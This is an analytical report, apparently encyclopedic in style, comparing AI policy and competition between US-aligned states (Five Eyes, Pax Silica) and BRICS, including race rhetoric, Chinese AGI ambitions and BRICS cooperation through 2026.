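# AI competition between US-aligned and BRICS states, and the role of intelligence alliances

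## The Five Eyes, BRICS and the terms of the comparison

Governments and commentators often describe the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as a contest between two camps. One is the United States and its allies, some of which share intelligence with Washington through the Five Eyes partnership. The other is BRICS, a forum of large emerging economies named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, in which China is the leading AI power. India and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) are in both camps, as members of BRICS and of Pax Silica, the coalition the United States launched in December 2025 to secure supply chains for chips, minerals and AI.

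The UAE entered Pax Silica in January 2026, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). India followed on 20 February, as Roy reported in *India joins U.S. ‘Pax Silica’ semiconductor alliance easing tariff and energy tensions* (2026). On 15 November both signed the coalition's San Francisco Declaration, alongside the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar and Singapore. In the text, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints, the ten governments undertook to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure together and resolved to set up working groups for the purpose. (The text has "super intelligence" where most readers would expect "artificial intelligence". President Donald Trump signed an executive order renaming the technology, as Business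 Standard's *India, US, 8 other nations sign declaration to safeguard AI supply chains* (2026) explains.)

Membership on the American side is also uneven. Canada and New Zealand belong to the Five Eyes, but neither signed in San Francisco. *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline from the Washington technology-policy think tank ITIF, counts 25 signatories of the coalition's founding declaration by August 2026, up from seven at the launch. Bean notes in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that critics have still faulted the coalition for leaving out Canada and for having no binding commitments.

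### The Five Eyes

The Five Eyes is the intelligence-sharing partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Its core is signals intelligence, which agencies gather by intercepting communications and other electronic signals. Each country takes part mainly through its signals agency: the US National Security Agency (NSA), the UK's Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), Canada's Communications Security Establishment (CSE), the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and New Zealand's Government Communications Security Bureau (GCSB).

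The partnership grew out of the Second World War, when the US Army and the US Navy each built separate ties with the British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand codebreakers. On 5 March 1946, the American and British governments formalized this cooperation for peacetime by signing the BRUSA Agreement, later renamed UKUSA. They spent the next ten years drafting and revising appendices on how the work would run, according to NSA's *UKUSA Agreement Release*. The agreement expanded to include Canada in 1948 and Australia and New Zealand in 1956, according to NSA's *Declassified UKUSA Signals Intelligence Agreement Documents Available* (2010).

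The 1946 text committed the two original parties to exchange the products of six kinds of work on foreign communications:

- collecting the traffic;
- acquiring communication documents and equipment;
- traffic analysis (working out who is sending to whom, when and how often);
- cryptanalysis, or codebreaking;
- decryption and translation;
- gathering information about foreign communications organisations, their practices and their equipment.

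Exchange was the default, and either party could leave something out only if the other agreed. Both stated that they meant to keep such exceptions to a minimum.

That text is not a reliable guide to today's practice, because the papers that NSA and GCHQ released in 2010 stop at 1956. The partners have also been slow to discuss the arrangement. Britain and the United States agreed at the outset to tell no third party about the pact, and GCHQ did not officially acknowledge it until 2006, according to Newsday's *Details of Cold War intelligence pact published*.

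Interviews fill part of the gap. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington and the Royal United Services Institute in London interviewed about 40 specialists in the United States and Britain for CSIS's *The Case for Cooperation*, written around the time of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. The paper describes two patterns of sharing. In one, a service concentrates on the targets that matter most to it and passes the results to its partners. In the other, all five governments routinely exchange a baseline of data. Several NSA and GCHQ veterans said they had worked more closely with their counterparts across the Atlantic than with other agencies at home, especially before the reforms that followed the attacks of September 2001.

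Each state still withholds some information, and CSIS assumes that some sources, methods and operations will stay national. Domestic law also limits sharing. American officials must review material with extra care before releasing it if it was collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, concerns US persons, or could help the recipient take lethal action. British officials have comparable obligations. Agencies often work around such limits by writing a "tearline", a less sensitive version of a report for a wider audience, but this takes a lot of work. At the time of the study, the disclosure policy covering all US intelligence agencies also did not distinguish the Five Eyes partners from other foreign states, although individual agencies had found ways to share faster with close allies.

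The five governments share signals intelligence much more fully than other kinds of intelligence, so it is too simple to describe them as having one pool of secrets. The study's main criticism was that other branches of British and American intelligence had never become as integrated.

Several other bodies have memberships that overlap with the Five Eyes, and reports on AI policy can easily confuse them with it. The Five Country Ministerial is a yearly meeting of the same five countries' home affairs, interior and security ministers. They last met in Sydney on 25 and 26 August 2026, and the UK government's *Five Country Ministerial Communiqué 2026* (2026) lists "artificial intelligence and national security" among their priorities, alongside terrorism and organised crime. The ministers' communiqués are political statements, distinct from both the exchange of intercepts between agencies and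 the technical advice on AI that the five countries' cyber security agencies issue together.

AUKUS is a defence partnership that Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced in 2021 to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines and jointly develop other military technology, including AI. Canada and New Zealand are not members. NATO is a treaty alliance whose members have promised to treat an armed attack on one of them as an attack on all. Of the Five Eyes countries, only the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada belong to it. The UKUSA agreement contains no such promise, and any obligation the five countries have to give one another military help comes from other treaties.

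### BRICS

Jim O'Neill, then an economist at Goldman Sachs, coined "BRIC" in 2001 as a label for investors, covering four fast-growing markets, according to Asialink's *The BRICS at 20*. The four governments later turned it into a diplomatic grouping. Their foreign ministers first met in 2006, on the margins of the United Nations General Assembly, and their leaders held the first summit in Yekaterinburg, Russia, in 2009, according to *About the BRICS*, a BRICS Brasil page from Brazil's 2025 chairmanship. Both 2006 and 2009 are used as the founding date, and the leaders celebrated the twentieth anniversary in 2026, counting from the ministers' meeting. South Africa joined in 2011, adding the "S".

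At a summit in Johannesburg in 2023, BRICS leaders invited six more states to join: Argentina, Egypt, Ethiopia, Iran, Saudi Arabia and the UAE. Argentina declined, and in June 2026 US officials named it among the countries about to join Pax Silica. Egypt, Ethiopia, Iran and the UAE became BRICS members in January 2024, and Indonesia followed a year later.

BRICS has ten or eleven members, depending on whether Saudi Arabia is counted, and published sources are inconsistent. BRICS Brasil's *Frequently Asked Questions about the BRICS* says there are ten members but lists eleven. The Tribune's *Saudi foreign minister arrives in New Delhi for BRICS Summit* (2026) describes the kingdom as both an invited country and a member. The Indian Express' *Why Saudi Arabia engages with BRICS without formally joining it* (2026) gives the clearest account. Successive chairs have listed Saudi Arabia, but Riyadh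 has never formally accepted the 2023 invitation, and its foreign minister attended the September 2026 summit as a guest. The newspaper attributes the hesitation largely to Saudi relations with the United States. Saudi Arabia depends on American weapons and is negotiating technology and civil nuclear agreements with Washington, and formal membership could complicate both. Ten confirmed members is therefore the safer count: Brazil, Russia, India, China, South Africa, Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran and the UAE.

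BRICS also has ten partner countries, a status its leaders created at their summit in Kazan, Russia, in October 2024: Belarus, Bolivia, Cuba, Kazakhstan, Malaysia, Nigeria, Thailand, Uganda, Uzbekistan and Vietnam. Partners attend the summit and the foreign ministers' meetings by invitation, may endorse the final documents, and join other meetings only if every member agrees. The entry criteria include good relations with all full members and a commitment not to adopt sanctions that the UN Security Council has not authorised. Partners can still work with Washington. Kazakhstan was due to sign the Pax Silica declaration in June 2026, and its president flew to New Delhi for the BRICS summit that September. Chatham House's *The India–China reset will continue at the BRICS summit* (2026) forecasts little further expansion for the foreseeable future, while members concentrate on absorbing the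 newcomers.

BRICS has little formal structure. It has no founding treaty, budget of its own or permanent secretariat, and Brazil, as chair, described it as a forum or coordination mechanism rather than an international organisation. The chair rotates every 1 January, and the member holding it sets the year's priorities, organises the summit and pays for the activities. India held the chair in 2026, for the fourth time according to SAnews' *India prepares to host BRICS Summit* (2026). Global Times' *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* (2026) reported that China takes over in 2027 and that the other leaders have already endorsed a summit there. BRICS still meets often. In their September declaration, reproduced in *BRICS Declaration 2026* (2026), the leaders counted more than four hundred meetings under the Indian chair, held in thirty Indian cities, with participants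 ranging from ministers to business groups.

BRICS decisions need consensus, which in practice means that nobody objects. In May 2026 the foreign ministers failed to agree on a joint statement because Iran and the UAE were at odds, according to Business Today's *BRICS flags unilateral tariffs, non tariff measures* (2026). India, as chair, issued a statement in its own name instead. It acknowledged differing views on the Middle East, and footnotes to two paragraphs recorded a member's reservations, according to *The Delhi Meeting* in India's World. By September, Indian diplomats had persuaded the members to accept a common text. Prime Minister Narendra Modi presented the draft to the summit, asked whether any member objected, heard no objection, and declared the 140-point BRICS New Delhi Declaration adopted.

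A text produced by this process shows what ten governments could all accept, but it is weak evidence that any one of them will act on a given paragraph.

BRICS members discuss security, but no BRICS treaty obliges them to defend one another or share intelligence. "Political and security" cooperation is one of the group's three official pillars, alongside economic and cultural cooperation. Africanews' *BRICS security meeting concludes in New Delhi amid global uncertainty* (2026) reported that senior security officials spent two days in New Delhi in June 2026 discussing geopolitical tensions. Some pairs of members, most notably Russia and China, cooperate closely on military matters outside the forum, while others are rivals. Chatham House credits the group's recent achievements to its ability to convene meetings. Its main example is the meeting between Modi and President Xi Jinping at the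 2024 summit, which began to repair relations between India and China.

### Frontier AI, compute, open-weight models and export controls

Comparisons of the two sides often use four technical terms. *Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. A model that was at the frontier a year ago may now be ordinary.

*Compute* is the processing power used to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from specialised chips, installed by the thousand in data centres.

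An *open-weight model* is one whose parameters (the numbers, learned in training, that determine its behaviour) anyone can download and run, subject to a licence. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters private, sells access to the model over the internet, and can later withdraw that access.

*Export controls* are legal limits on supplying goods, software or access to foreign countries or persons. In AI, governments have applied them mainly to advanced chips and chipmaking machines.

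### Comparing unlike institutions

The Five Eyes is a security partnership, and BRICS is a diplomatic and economic forum. Five Eyes agencies have a standing commitment to share secret material and have done so for some eighty years. BRICS governments meet regularly and issue joint declarations. It makes sense to compare the two as groups of states, by adding up their members' compute, the frontier models their companies have built, or their government spending, but treating them as the same type of institution misrepresents both.

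BRICS is not an alliance, and China cannot count on Brazilian or Indian data centres in a confrontation with the United States. Its members could not agree on a statement about the Middle East in May, so they are unlikely to pool their most sensitive technology. The Five Eyes is a pact about foreign communications rather than an AI programme, and it gives Canada or Australia no right to a model that an American company has trained.

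BRICS is the looser grouping, but it isn't necessarily less important for AI. Its members produce about 40% of world output at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for price differences between countries. Governments with that much economic weight can influence technical standards, UN resolutions and the market for AI products without a treaty among them. Chatham House is more doubtful, and raises the possibility that small, exclusive groupings, such as the recent defence pact between Pakistan, Turkey and Saudi Arabia, will come to matter more than broad ones like BRICS.

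The Five Eyes are only part of the American side. Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands are not members, but their companies make memory chips, materials and chipmaking machines that the AI industry cannot easily replace, and all three have signed up to Pax Silica. "US-aligned states" is a better name for the wider group, provided it means only that a state coordinates its AI or chip policy with Washington. By that definition, India and the UAE are both US-aligned states and BRICS members. A total for "BRICS investment in AI" would combine Emirati and Chinese money, although the UAE has promised Washington and eight other governments that it will help keep sensitive technology out of hostile hands.

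## What each side means by an AI race

American officials say the United States is racing China for AI. Chinese leaders more often speak of cooperation, although Chen Yixin, who heads China's Ministry of State Security (its main civilian intelligence service), also describes AI as a field of rivalry between major powers. They are not always talking about the same thing. "Race" can mean at least four contests:

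1. *A contest to reach a decisive capability first.* The winner builds an AI system so far ahead of the others that nobody can catch up, for instance because it designs its own successors or defeats every rival's cyber defences. People who have this in mind often name the goal as artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans at nearly all intellectual work, or as superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds them.
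2. *An arms race in military systems.* A country is ahead if its forces can find targets, make decisions and strike better than its opponents' forces. The lead can change hands many times.
3. *A contest for markets and standards.* A country wins if foreign governments and companies buy its chips, build on its models and adopt its technical rules.
4. *A contest to put AI to use.* A country does well if its factories, hospitals and offices get a lot out of AI. Its rival can do equally well.

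Only the contest for a decisive capability has a finish line. Advice that makes sense in that contest, such as never pausing or sharing, can be bad in others. For example, a country that keeps its best models to itself gives up foreign customers.

### Four policies as tests

American controls on AI chips are the policy that looks most like a race for a decisive capability, since compute is what a rival would need most. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) calls denying advanced compute to adversaries a matter of both geostrategic competition and national security. But the reasons it gives, that compute brings economic dynamism and new military capabilities, fit an arms race or a contest for markets just as well. The plan also promises a supportive environment for American open-weight models, which Chinese engineers can download too. That would be an odd policy if officials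 expected a single model to decide the race, unless they assumed the best models would stay closed.

Evidence of an arms race is easier to find. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, President Trump promised "a decisive and enduring AI advantage" over any adversary. He thus set the goal relative to opponents, as states in an arms race do. He gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update the directive on autonomous weapons, and defence and intelligence chiefs 120 days to speed up procurement so that their staff would no longer have weaker models than the public. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets the memorandum, which replaced a Biden-era one, as a shift in priority from caution to speed of adoption. Trump still required the systems to be reliable and controllable, and kept commanders accountable for lawful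 use. The Action Plan had already asked the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to regularly compare AI adoption by American, competing and adversary security services, and to adjust their own programmes accordingly.

A US plan to promote American companies abroad closely fits the view of the AI race as a contest for markets. Amar Ujala's *ट्रंप का नया दांव* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that in mid-November 2026 the Trump administration was preparing to name more than two dozen companies "national champions", including Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies could get faster export licences, official backing in foreign markets and access to federal funding. Foreign buyers could get processors and AI systems as one package. The stated aim is for these buyers to choose American technology over Chinese.

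On 20 November, however, Trump threatened "tremendous penalties" against American companies that build data centres abroad, saying China would take them all, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump says he’ll penalize U.S. companies that build data centers* (2026). The two policies can coexist, because a foreign customer can put American chips in its own data centre. But an American cloud company that is not allowed to build in a customer's country has less to sell there.

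China's AI Plus initiative, which the State Council (China's cabinet) set out in 2025, is mostly about putting AI to use. Cowhig's *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026) describes it as an umbrella strategy for spreading AI through the economy, government, research and daily life, rather than a single funding programme or technology project. Its six areas are science, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and global cooperation. The last covers AI assistance to developing countries, so AI Plus is also partly a bid for foreign markets.

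Washington shares this concern about adoption. The White House's Action Plan says the bottleneck is slow adoption, especially in large, established organisations, and not necessarily a shortage of models. Neither government needs the other to fail at adoption, because better diagnosis at a Chinese hospital, for example, does not harm an American one.

### Washington's language

The Action Plan opens by claiming that the United States is in a race "to achieve global dominance" in AI, which it and its allies must win as America won the space race. The comparison is awkward because the space race had an agreed finish, a person on the Moon, and the White House named no equivalent for AI. It argued instead that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain the economic and military benefits. Much of the plan follows from this theory about markets, including proposals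 to ease regulation, build data centres and power plants, and export the full range of American AI products to any country willing to join "America's AI alliance".

The plan does not mention AGI, superintelligence, the Five Eyes or BRICS. It gives no date or measure for deciding when the race is over, and it does not propose talks with Beijing about shared dangers. The White House wanted to press what it called "allies and partners" to copy American export controls. Those that supplied what the United States withheld could face penalties, including secondary tariffs.

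Later official wording has changed little. The government's web page on the plan, *AI Action Plan*, still describes a race for dominance but promises "security" benefits instead of the original's "military" ones. In September 2026, Trump told reporters in Ireland that "whoever wins AI wins", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026). At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said the United States opposed any form of "globalist regulation" of AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). The next day he ranked the United States first and China second, and said there was no third place.

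In Shenzhen he also called his country the world leader in superintelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" as its name for AI, so the remark is not evidence that Washington is racing for a decisive capability.

Despite his competitive slogans, Trump has also discussed cooperation on AI with Beijing. He and President Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to open an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. In November, at the same news conference where he ranked the countries, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "some joint guardrails", but he gave no details.

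### The five countries on "state threats"

The other Five Eyes governments do not necessarily share the American vocabulary. When the home affairs and security ministers of the five countries met in Sydney in August 2026, they wrote of "state threats" in their joint statement, *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (Australian Department of Home Affairs, 2026). They warned that hostile states were becoming bolder and using proxies more. Their examples were cyber attacks, intimidation of people living abroad, targeting of critical infrastructure, harmful foreign investment and exploitation of supply chains. They said advanced technology, including AI, was amplifying all this.

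The ministers promised to work with industry on timely access to frontier AI models and discussed which model features might call for extra government scrutiny.

The statement names no hostile state and does not mention a race, a lead or a winner. It is framed as defence against interference, which leaves each government free to decide whom it has in mind. That probably suits Australia and New Zealand, whose largest trading partner is China. The statement is therefore poor evidence that the UK, Canada, Australia or New Zealand sees AI as a race in the sense that the US does.

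### Beijing's two vocabularies

Chinese officials tell foreign audiences that AI should develop "for good and for all" (*xiangshan puhui*). The phrase appears in the June 2026 Chinese industry weekly *网信产业动态周报*, in an item based on state television's account of the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which Beijing was then setting up. The organisation was meant to answer developing countries' calls and narrow the gap in access to AI. In Shanghai that July, Xi warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices" and said AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

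This language leaves out China's own interest. At the BRICS summit in September, Xi offered to lead an open-source AI community for the members. ETV Bharat's *Xi Jinping Pushes Open Source AI Plan At BRICS Summit In Delhi* (2026) describes Beijing as promoting open models to developing nations as a cheaper alternative while it competes with Washington for leadership. Countries that build on Chinese models may come to depend on Chinese updates and engineers, so offering AI "for all" is also a way to compete for markets. The BRICS leaders did not include Xi's proposal in their New Delhi Declaration.

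Chen Yixin's vocabulary is much harsher. In an article that the official magazine *China Cyberspace* posted on 13 September 2026, he wrote that the world's technological competition now centres on AI, and that the major powers have a new field of strategic rivalry in it. He then listed six dangers:

- hostile forces using deepfakes and bots against China's political system
- AI that finds and exploits software flaws
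- espionage and leaks of data
- a monopoly that unbalances technological development
- damage to social governance, where law lags behind the technology
- a transformation of warfare

Chen criticises foreign governments in his discussion of monopoly. "Relevant countries", he wrote, use their lead in theory, model design and compute to hold others back in the name of national security, through entity lists (blacklists of companies), technology controls, monopolised industry standards and closed-source ecosystems. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险* reads the passage as veiled criticism of the United States. That reading is hard to doubt, since the Entity List is an American trade blacklist. Chen was more direct about cyber attacks. 金融界's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) quotes him citing two American companies' models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as the sign that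 hacking has entered an age of automated attack and defence.

A year earlier, in the same magazine, Chen had already accused certain countries of forming alliances and monopolising rules to block China's cooperation abroad, and called this the greatest external risk to its cybersecurity, according to Jiang's *Security minister warns of growing cyberthreats* (2025). In April 2026 he listed the "great power technology contest" among six threats to the country, alongside terrorism and separatism, according to Trivium China's *China’s spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026).

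Chen's charge is accurate on blacklists and controls, and the White House would probably not dispute it, since the Action Plan has a section on closing loopholes in the chip controls. Chen is partly right about closed ecosystems. The leading American models are closed, but that is the companies' choice, and the US government's stated policy is to encourage open models. China also restricts exports in the name of security, most notably of rare earths.

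Calls for slower development from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were dominating the American debate that weekend. Chen did not mention them, according to Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report. An Agence France-Presse dispatch, carried in Arabic in Shorouk News' *رئيس الاستخبارات الصينية يحذر*, noted that he did not address existential risk or the need to slow down. He proposed tighter supervision at home and self-reliance in key technologies, including advanced chips. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) gives the article a more diplomatic ending, in which Chen opposes "hegemonism and technological barriers" and calls for open international rules.

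### The BRICS statement of July 2025

China's diplomatic language overlaps with the Statement on the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence, which the BRICS leaders issued at their summit in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025. The statement was their first joint text on the subject and contains three recurring demands.

The leaders want *sovereignty*: each country should write its own AI rules and build its own capacity. They want *access*, including to "critical components", a phrase that presumably covers chips, and they object to technical standards that shut out smaller companies and developing economies. And they want the United Nations at the centre, with fragmentation and duplication of governance efforts "avoided at all costs". (China founded a separate AI organisation a year later, and Russia, Brazil and Indonesia joined it. Its supporters can answer that it complements the UN, but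 the fit is not obvious.)

Jiang Qingquan, a BRICS specialist at Xiamen University of Technology, told China Daily that the statement corrects a fixation on security risks (*BRICS pivotal in formulating AI rules*, 2026). In his reading, governments should work out how every country can get and use AI before they ask how to regulate it. This describes the statement's emphasis fairly, though the leaders also called for human oversight, independent audits and protection against misuse.

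The guidelines' largest omission is military AI, which they deliberately exclude, so the leaders made no commitments on the systems that Russia, China, India and others are building for their armed forces. The leaders named no country as an obstacle to access, did not mention export controls, and set no funding or deadlines. Several clauses, including the one that encourages open-source development, defer to national policies and priorities, which leaves China free to close its models at any time.

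Unlike the White House, the BRICS leaders wrote about AGI. They called for a prudent approach and warned that AGI "concentrated in the hands of a few actors" could deepen inequality and create new forms of dependence. They did not list losing control of AGI among the dangers. Their warning reads like the concern of countries that expect others to build AGI first.

India and the UAE endorsed all this in 2025, including the right of access to chips. Within eight months they had also joined the American supply-chain coalition, whose members control the chips, and they saw no need to choose between the two.

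### Whether talk of a race creates one

Some researchers think that the word itself does harm. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the University of Cambridge, argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that race rhetoric is dangerous even if nobody is seriously racing. They treated this as a separate problem from the risks of a real race and the risks of somebody winning it. Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), where he disputed the claim that the United States and China were both sprinting towards a decisive form of AI. Step by step, the argument is roughly this:

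1. Leaders tell their citizens that AI is a race that one country will win.
2. Officials in the rival country take this as a statement of intent. They can't see inside the other side's laboratories, so they plan for the worst.
3. Fear of coming second makes every delay look costly. Governments and companies then cut back on safety work, public debate and talks with the rival.
4. Each side watches the other speed up, and concludes that the talk of a race was right all along.

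If all four steps hold, two countries that started with different aims can end up in a race neither planned. The Cold War is a partial precedent. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviets had only a handful of intercontinental missiles, but the United States still went on to deploy a thousand Minuteman missiles.

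Leaders clearly talk this way, at least in Washington, and there is direct evidence that fear of losing weakens caution. In September 2026, a day after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, Trump played down the case for tighter checks and said he was more worried about losing the lead to China.

The steps that concern Beijing's reaction are harder to show. Chen writes like an official preparing for the worst, but he cites American actions, namely new models and trade controls. He could have published almost the same article if Trump had never used the word "race".

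The main reply to Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh is that the rivalry is real whatever anyone calls it. In 2017, eight years before the Action Plan, China's State Council announced that the country should become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Washington restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, which gave Beijing a solid reason to build its own. Armed forces would still want better targeting and companies would still want customers if the vocabulary were gentler. Talk of a race does not rule out agreements either, since Trump announced guardrails with Xi in the same hour that he ranked the competitors.

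Both sides have a point, and they are partly talking about different contests. The reply is convincing for military systems and markets, where each government can watch what the other buys, sells and deploys. It is much weaker for a decisive capability, where the main evidence of a rival's effort is what people say about it and a mistaken belief could do the most damage. Much therefore depends on whether China's leaders are actually trying to reach AGI first.

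### Whether Beijing is pursuing AGI

There is some evidence that China is pursuing AGI. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the usual Chinese term for AGI. Chen writes of mobilising resources nationwide to achieve a "systemic leap" in China's AI capabilities, and AI Plus includes scientific foundation models and automated research. The AI company DeepSeek says its mission is to achieve AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in 2025 that superintelligence was the eventual goal. Chinese scholars also discuss AGI openly. *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a Tsinghua collection on AI in the two countries, includes an essay comparing the American and Chinese paths to AGI.

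Each of these items is weaker evidence than it looks. *Tongyong rengong zhineng* can also mean "general-purpose AI", which covers any modern chatbot, and the Politburo may have meant only that. A company's ambition does not show what the state is aiming for, and every government wants a leap in capabilities.

The evidence on the other side comes from the leadership's statements and policies. In his article's passage on development policy, Chen calls for "an application-oriented approach", driven by innovation and with security as the baseline. AI Plus is a plan to get AI into factories, phones, schools and government offices. Xi offers Chinese open-source technology to other countries, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that whoever has the best model will dominate the rest. Chen's silence on existential risk points the same way, but only weakly. A security minister who expected a decisive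 capability soon would have reason to worry about it, but also reason to keep quiet.

A country may be racing for AGI even if its official plans don't mention it. The US Action Plan doesn't mention AGI either, yet OpenAI and other American companies have pursued it openly for years with the government's encouragement. Chinese companies could likewise develop AGI under a policy written for factories and hospitals, and a secret state programme would not appear in published plans.

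Judging by the public record, China's leaders want very capable AI that does not depend on American suppliers, and they want it used everywhere. There is only weak evidence that they have organised national policy around reaching AGI before the United States.

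## Whether BRICS acts as a bloc in AI

BRICS would be a bloc in AI if outsiders had to deal with its members as one party. Three tests show how close it comes:

- *Common policy*: the members follow the same rules, or at least hold the same position, even when it costs some of them something.
- *Pooled resources*: they put money, compute, data or models into something they control together.
- *Exclusion*: they keep the benefits from non-members, or stay out of arrangements that rivals run.

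The European Union acts as a bloc on both AI policy and resources. Its members share one AI law. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand tests of AI models, limit their sale and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, according to ETV Bharat. European governments also buy supercomputers together through a body called EuroHPC. BRICS could do much less than this and still count as a bloc, but it would need some shared policy or resources.

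### Common policy

The New Delhi Declaration, which the BRICS leaders adopted on 12 September 2026, mentions AI throughout. The main passage, which Mint (2026) quotes, is a single sentence in which the leaders "note" that international cooperation on AI would be essential to a fair and prosperous future for all countries, especially those of the Global South (roughly, the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America). It contains no target, deadline or sum of money.

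BRICS leaders committed to implementing the statement on AI governance from their 2025 summit in Rio. But one of its main demands was that each country should write its own AI rules, so a government can keep much of the promise by doing what it had already planned.

Most of the September wording isn't specific to BRICS either. In February 2026 India had hosted the AI Impact Summit, a global meeting which, like the BRICS one, took place in New Delhi and produced a "New Delhi Declaration". CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) lists the February declaration's seven pillars: human capital, access for social empowerment, trustworthy AI, energy efficiency, AI for science, democratising AI resources, and economic growth and social good. The BRICS leaders' sentence covers five of the seven in nearly the same words, omitting only human capital and social empowerment. India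 hosted both meetings, which probably explains the resemblance.

The United States and China both endorsed the February declaration, as did the UK and the EU, according to Bhavsar (2026), in *AI Impact Summit 2026*. So the Trump administration had already accepted most of what the BRICS leaders would say about AI seven months later. That was easy to do, because the February text is voluntary and non-binding, and so are the schemes attached to it, such as a charter on spreading access to basic AI tools. (The number of endorsers grew slightly. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gives 88 countries and international organisations, and CADE gives 91.)

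Some of the September text does reflect typical BRICS concerns. The leaders called for deeper cooperation towards a "sovereign and self-reliant digital ecosystem", but did not say on whom they wanted to rely less. They supported "fair remuneration" for rights holders, including when developers train AI on protected works, and warned that models can misappropriate or misrepresent cultures that are poorly represented in the training data. The Tribune's *BRICS Delhi Declaration puts AI at the heart of cooperation on growth* (2026) reports that the members' intellectual property offices are also to work together more on AI.

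A joint position on paying for training data could matter in trade negotiations. It would also test the group's unity, because Chinese companies that train large models might have to pay, while writers and publishers in Brazil or Ethiopia would hope to be paid. The leaders avoided the problem by not setting a rate or a rule.

BRICS members share a vocabulary and a list of aspirations for AI policy, but little in either would make a member change its own policies.

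### Pooled resources

At the summit, Xi Jinping made proposals that could have changed this. He said China would lead a BRICS community for open-source AI, in which members would cooperate on building and using large language models (the type of AI behind chatbots). China would also support seminars and training courses. He separately proposed a cloud platform for a BRICS "digital ecosystem", and more cooperation on digital skills and intelligent manufacturing. If the members had taken up both the community and the cloud platform, they could have ended up sharing models and perhaps the computing infrastructure to run them.

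For now, both ideas are Chinese proposals rather than BRICS programmes. The Indian Express points out that neither is in the declaration. The summit documents also do not specify which models the community would use, where the cloud platform would be located, how it would handle data or which countries would take part.

ETV Bharat takes the omission of Xi's proposal from the declaration as a sign that other members, including India and the UAE, have not fully embraced China's vision. That may be right, but the dates make the omission weak evidence. El Ciudadano's *BRICS New Delhi Declaration 2026 (Full version english)* (2026) dates the text Saturday 12 September, and ETV Bharat reports that Xi gave his speech on the Sunday. The leaders could hardly have included a proposal he made in public a day later. Chinese diplomats may have tried to get it into the draft beforehand and met resistance,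 but that would need separate evidence.

The leaders agreed to share little. They noted a proposal for a common repository of digital public infrastructure, meaning basic public software such as payment and identity systems. They welcomed a network of start-up incubators, but only further consideration of a start-up fund.

The submarine cable project is an example of how slowly BRICS moves. A high-speed network between the members would let AI companies in one country use data centres in another. In July 2025 the leaders welcomed discussion of a feasibility study for the network. Fourteen months later a task force had finished a requirements document, and the leaders encouraged their science and technology committee to propose next steps for the study. Any cooperation is to be voluntary.

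BRICS members share more in cyber security. In finance, they have a Rapid Information Security Channel and hold annual cyber exercises. Their leaders have also backed more exchanges between national computer emergency response teams. This cooperation is somewhat like that between the Five Eyes countries' cyber agencies, but it concerns attacks and defences and gives no member access to another's chips or models.

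### Exclusion

BRICS leaves its members free to join other AI bodies, including American ones. In 2026 they scattered.

China's main project is the World AI Cooperation Organisation. Beijing proposed it in July 2025, and for a year no country formally announced that it would join, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes an independent intergovernmental organisation, based in Shanghai, that is meant to uphold the purposes of the UN Charter and promote cooperation on AI and its governance.

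Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, named only a few of the signatories. Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up* has a full list. The site is an unlikely authority on treaties, but its list matches Reuters' count of ten African and twelve Asian states and includes every country that Reuters and Xinhua named.

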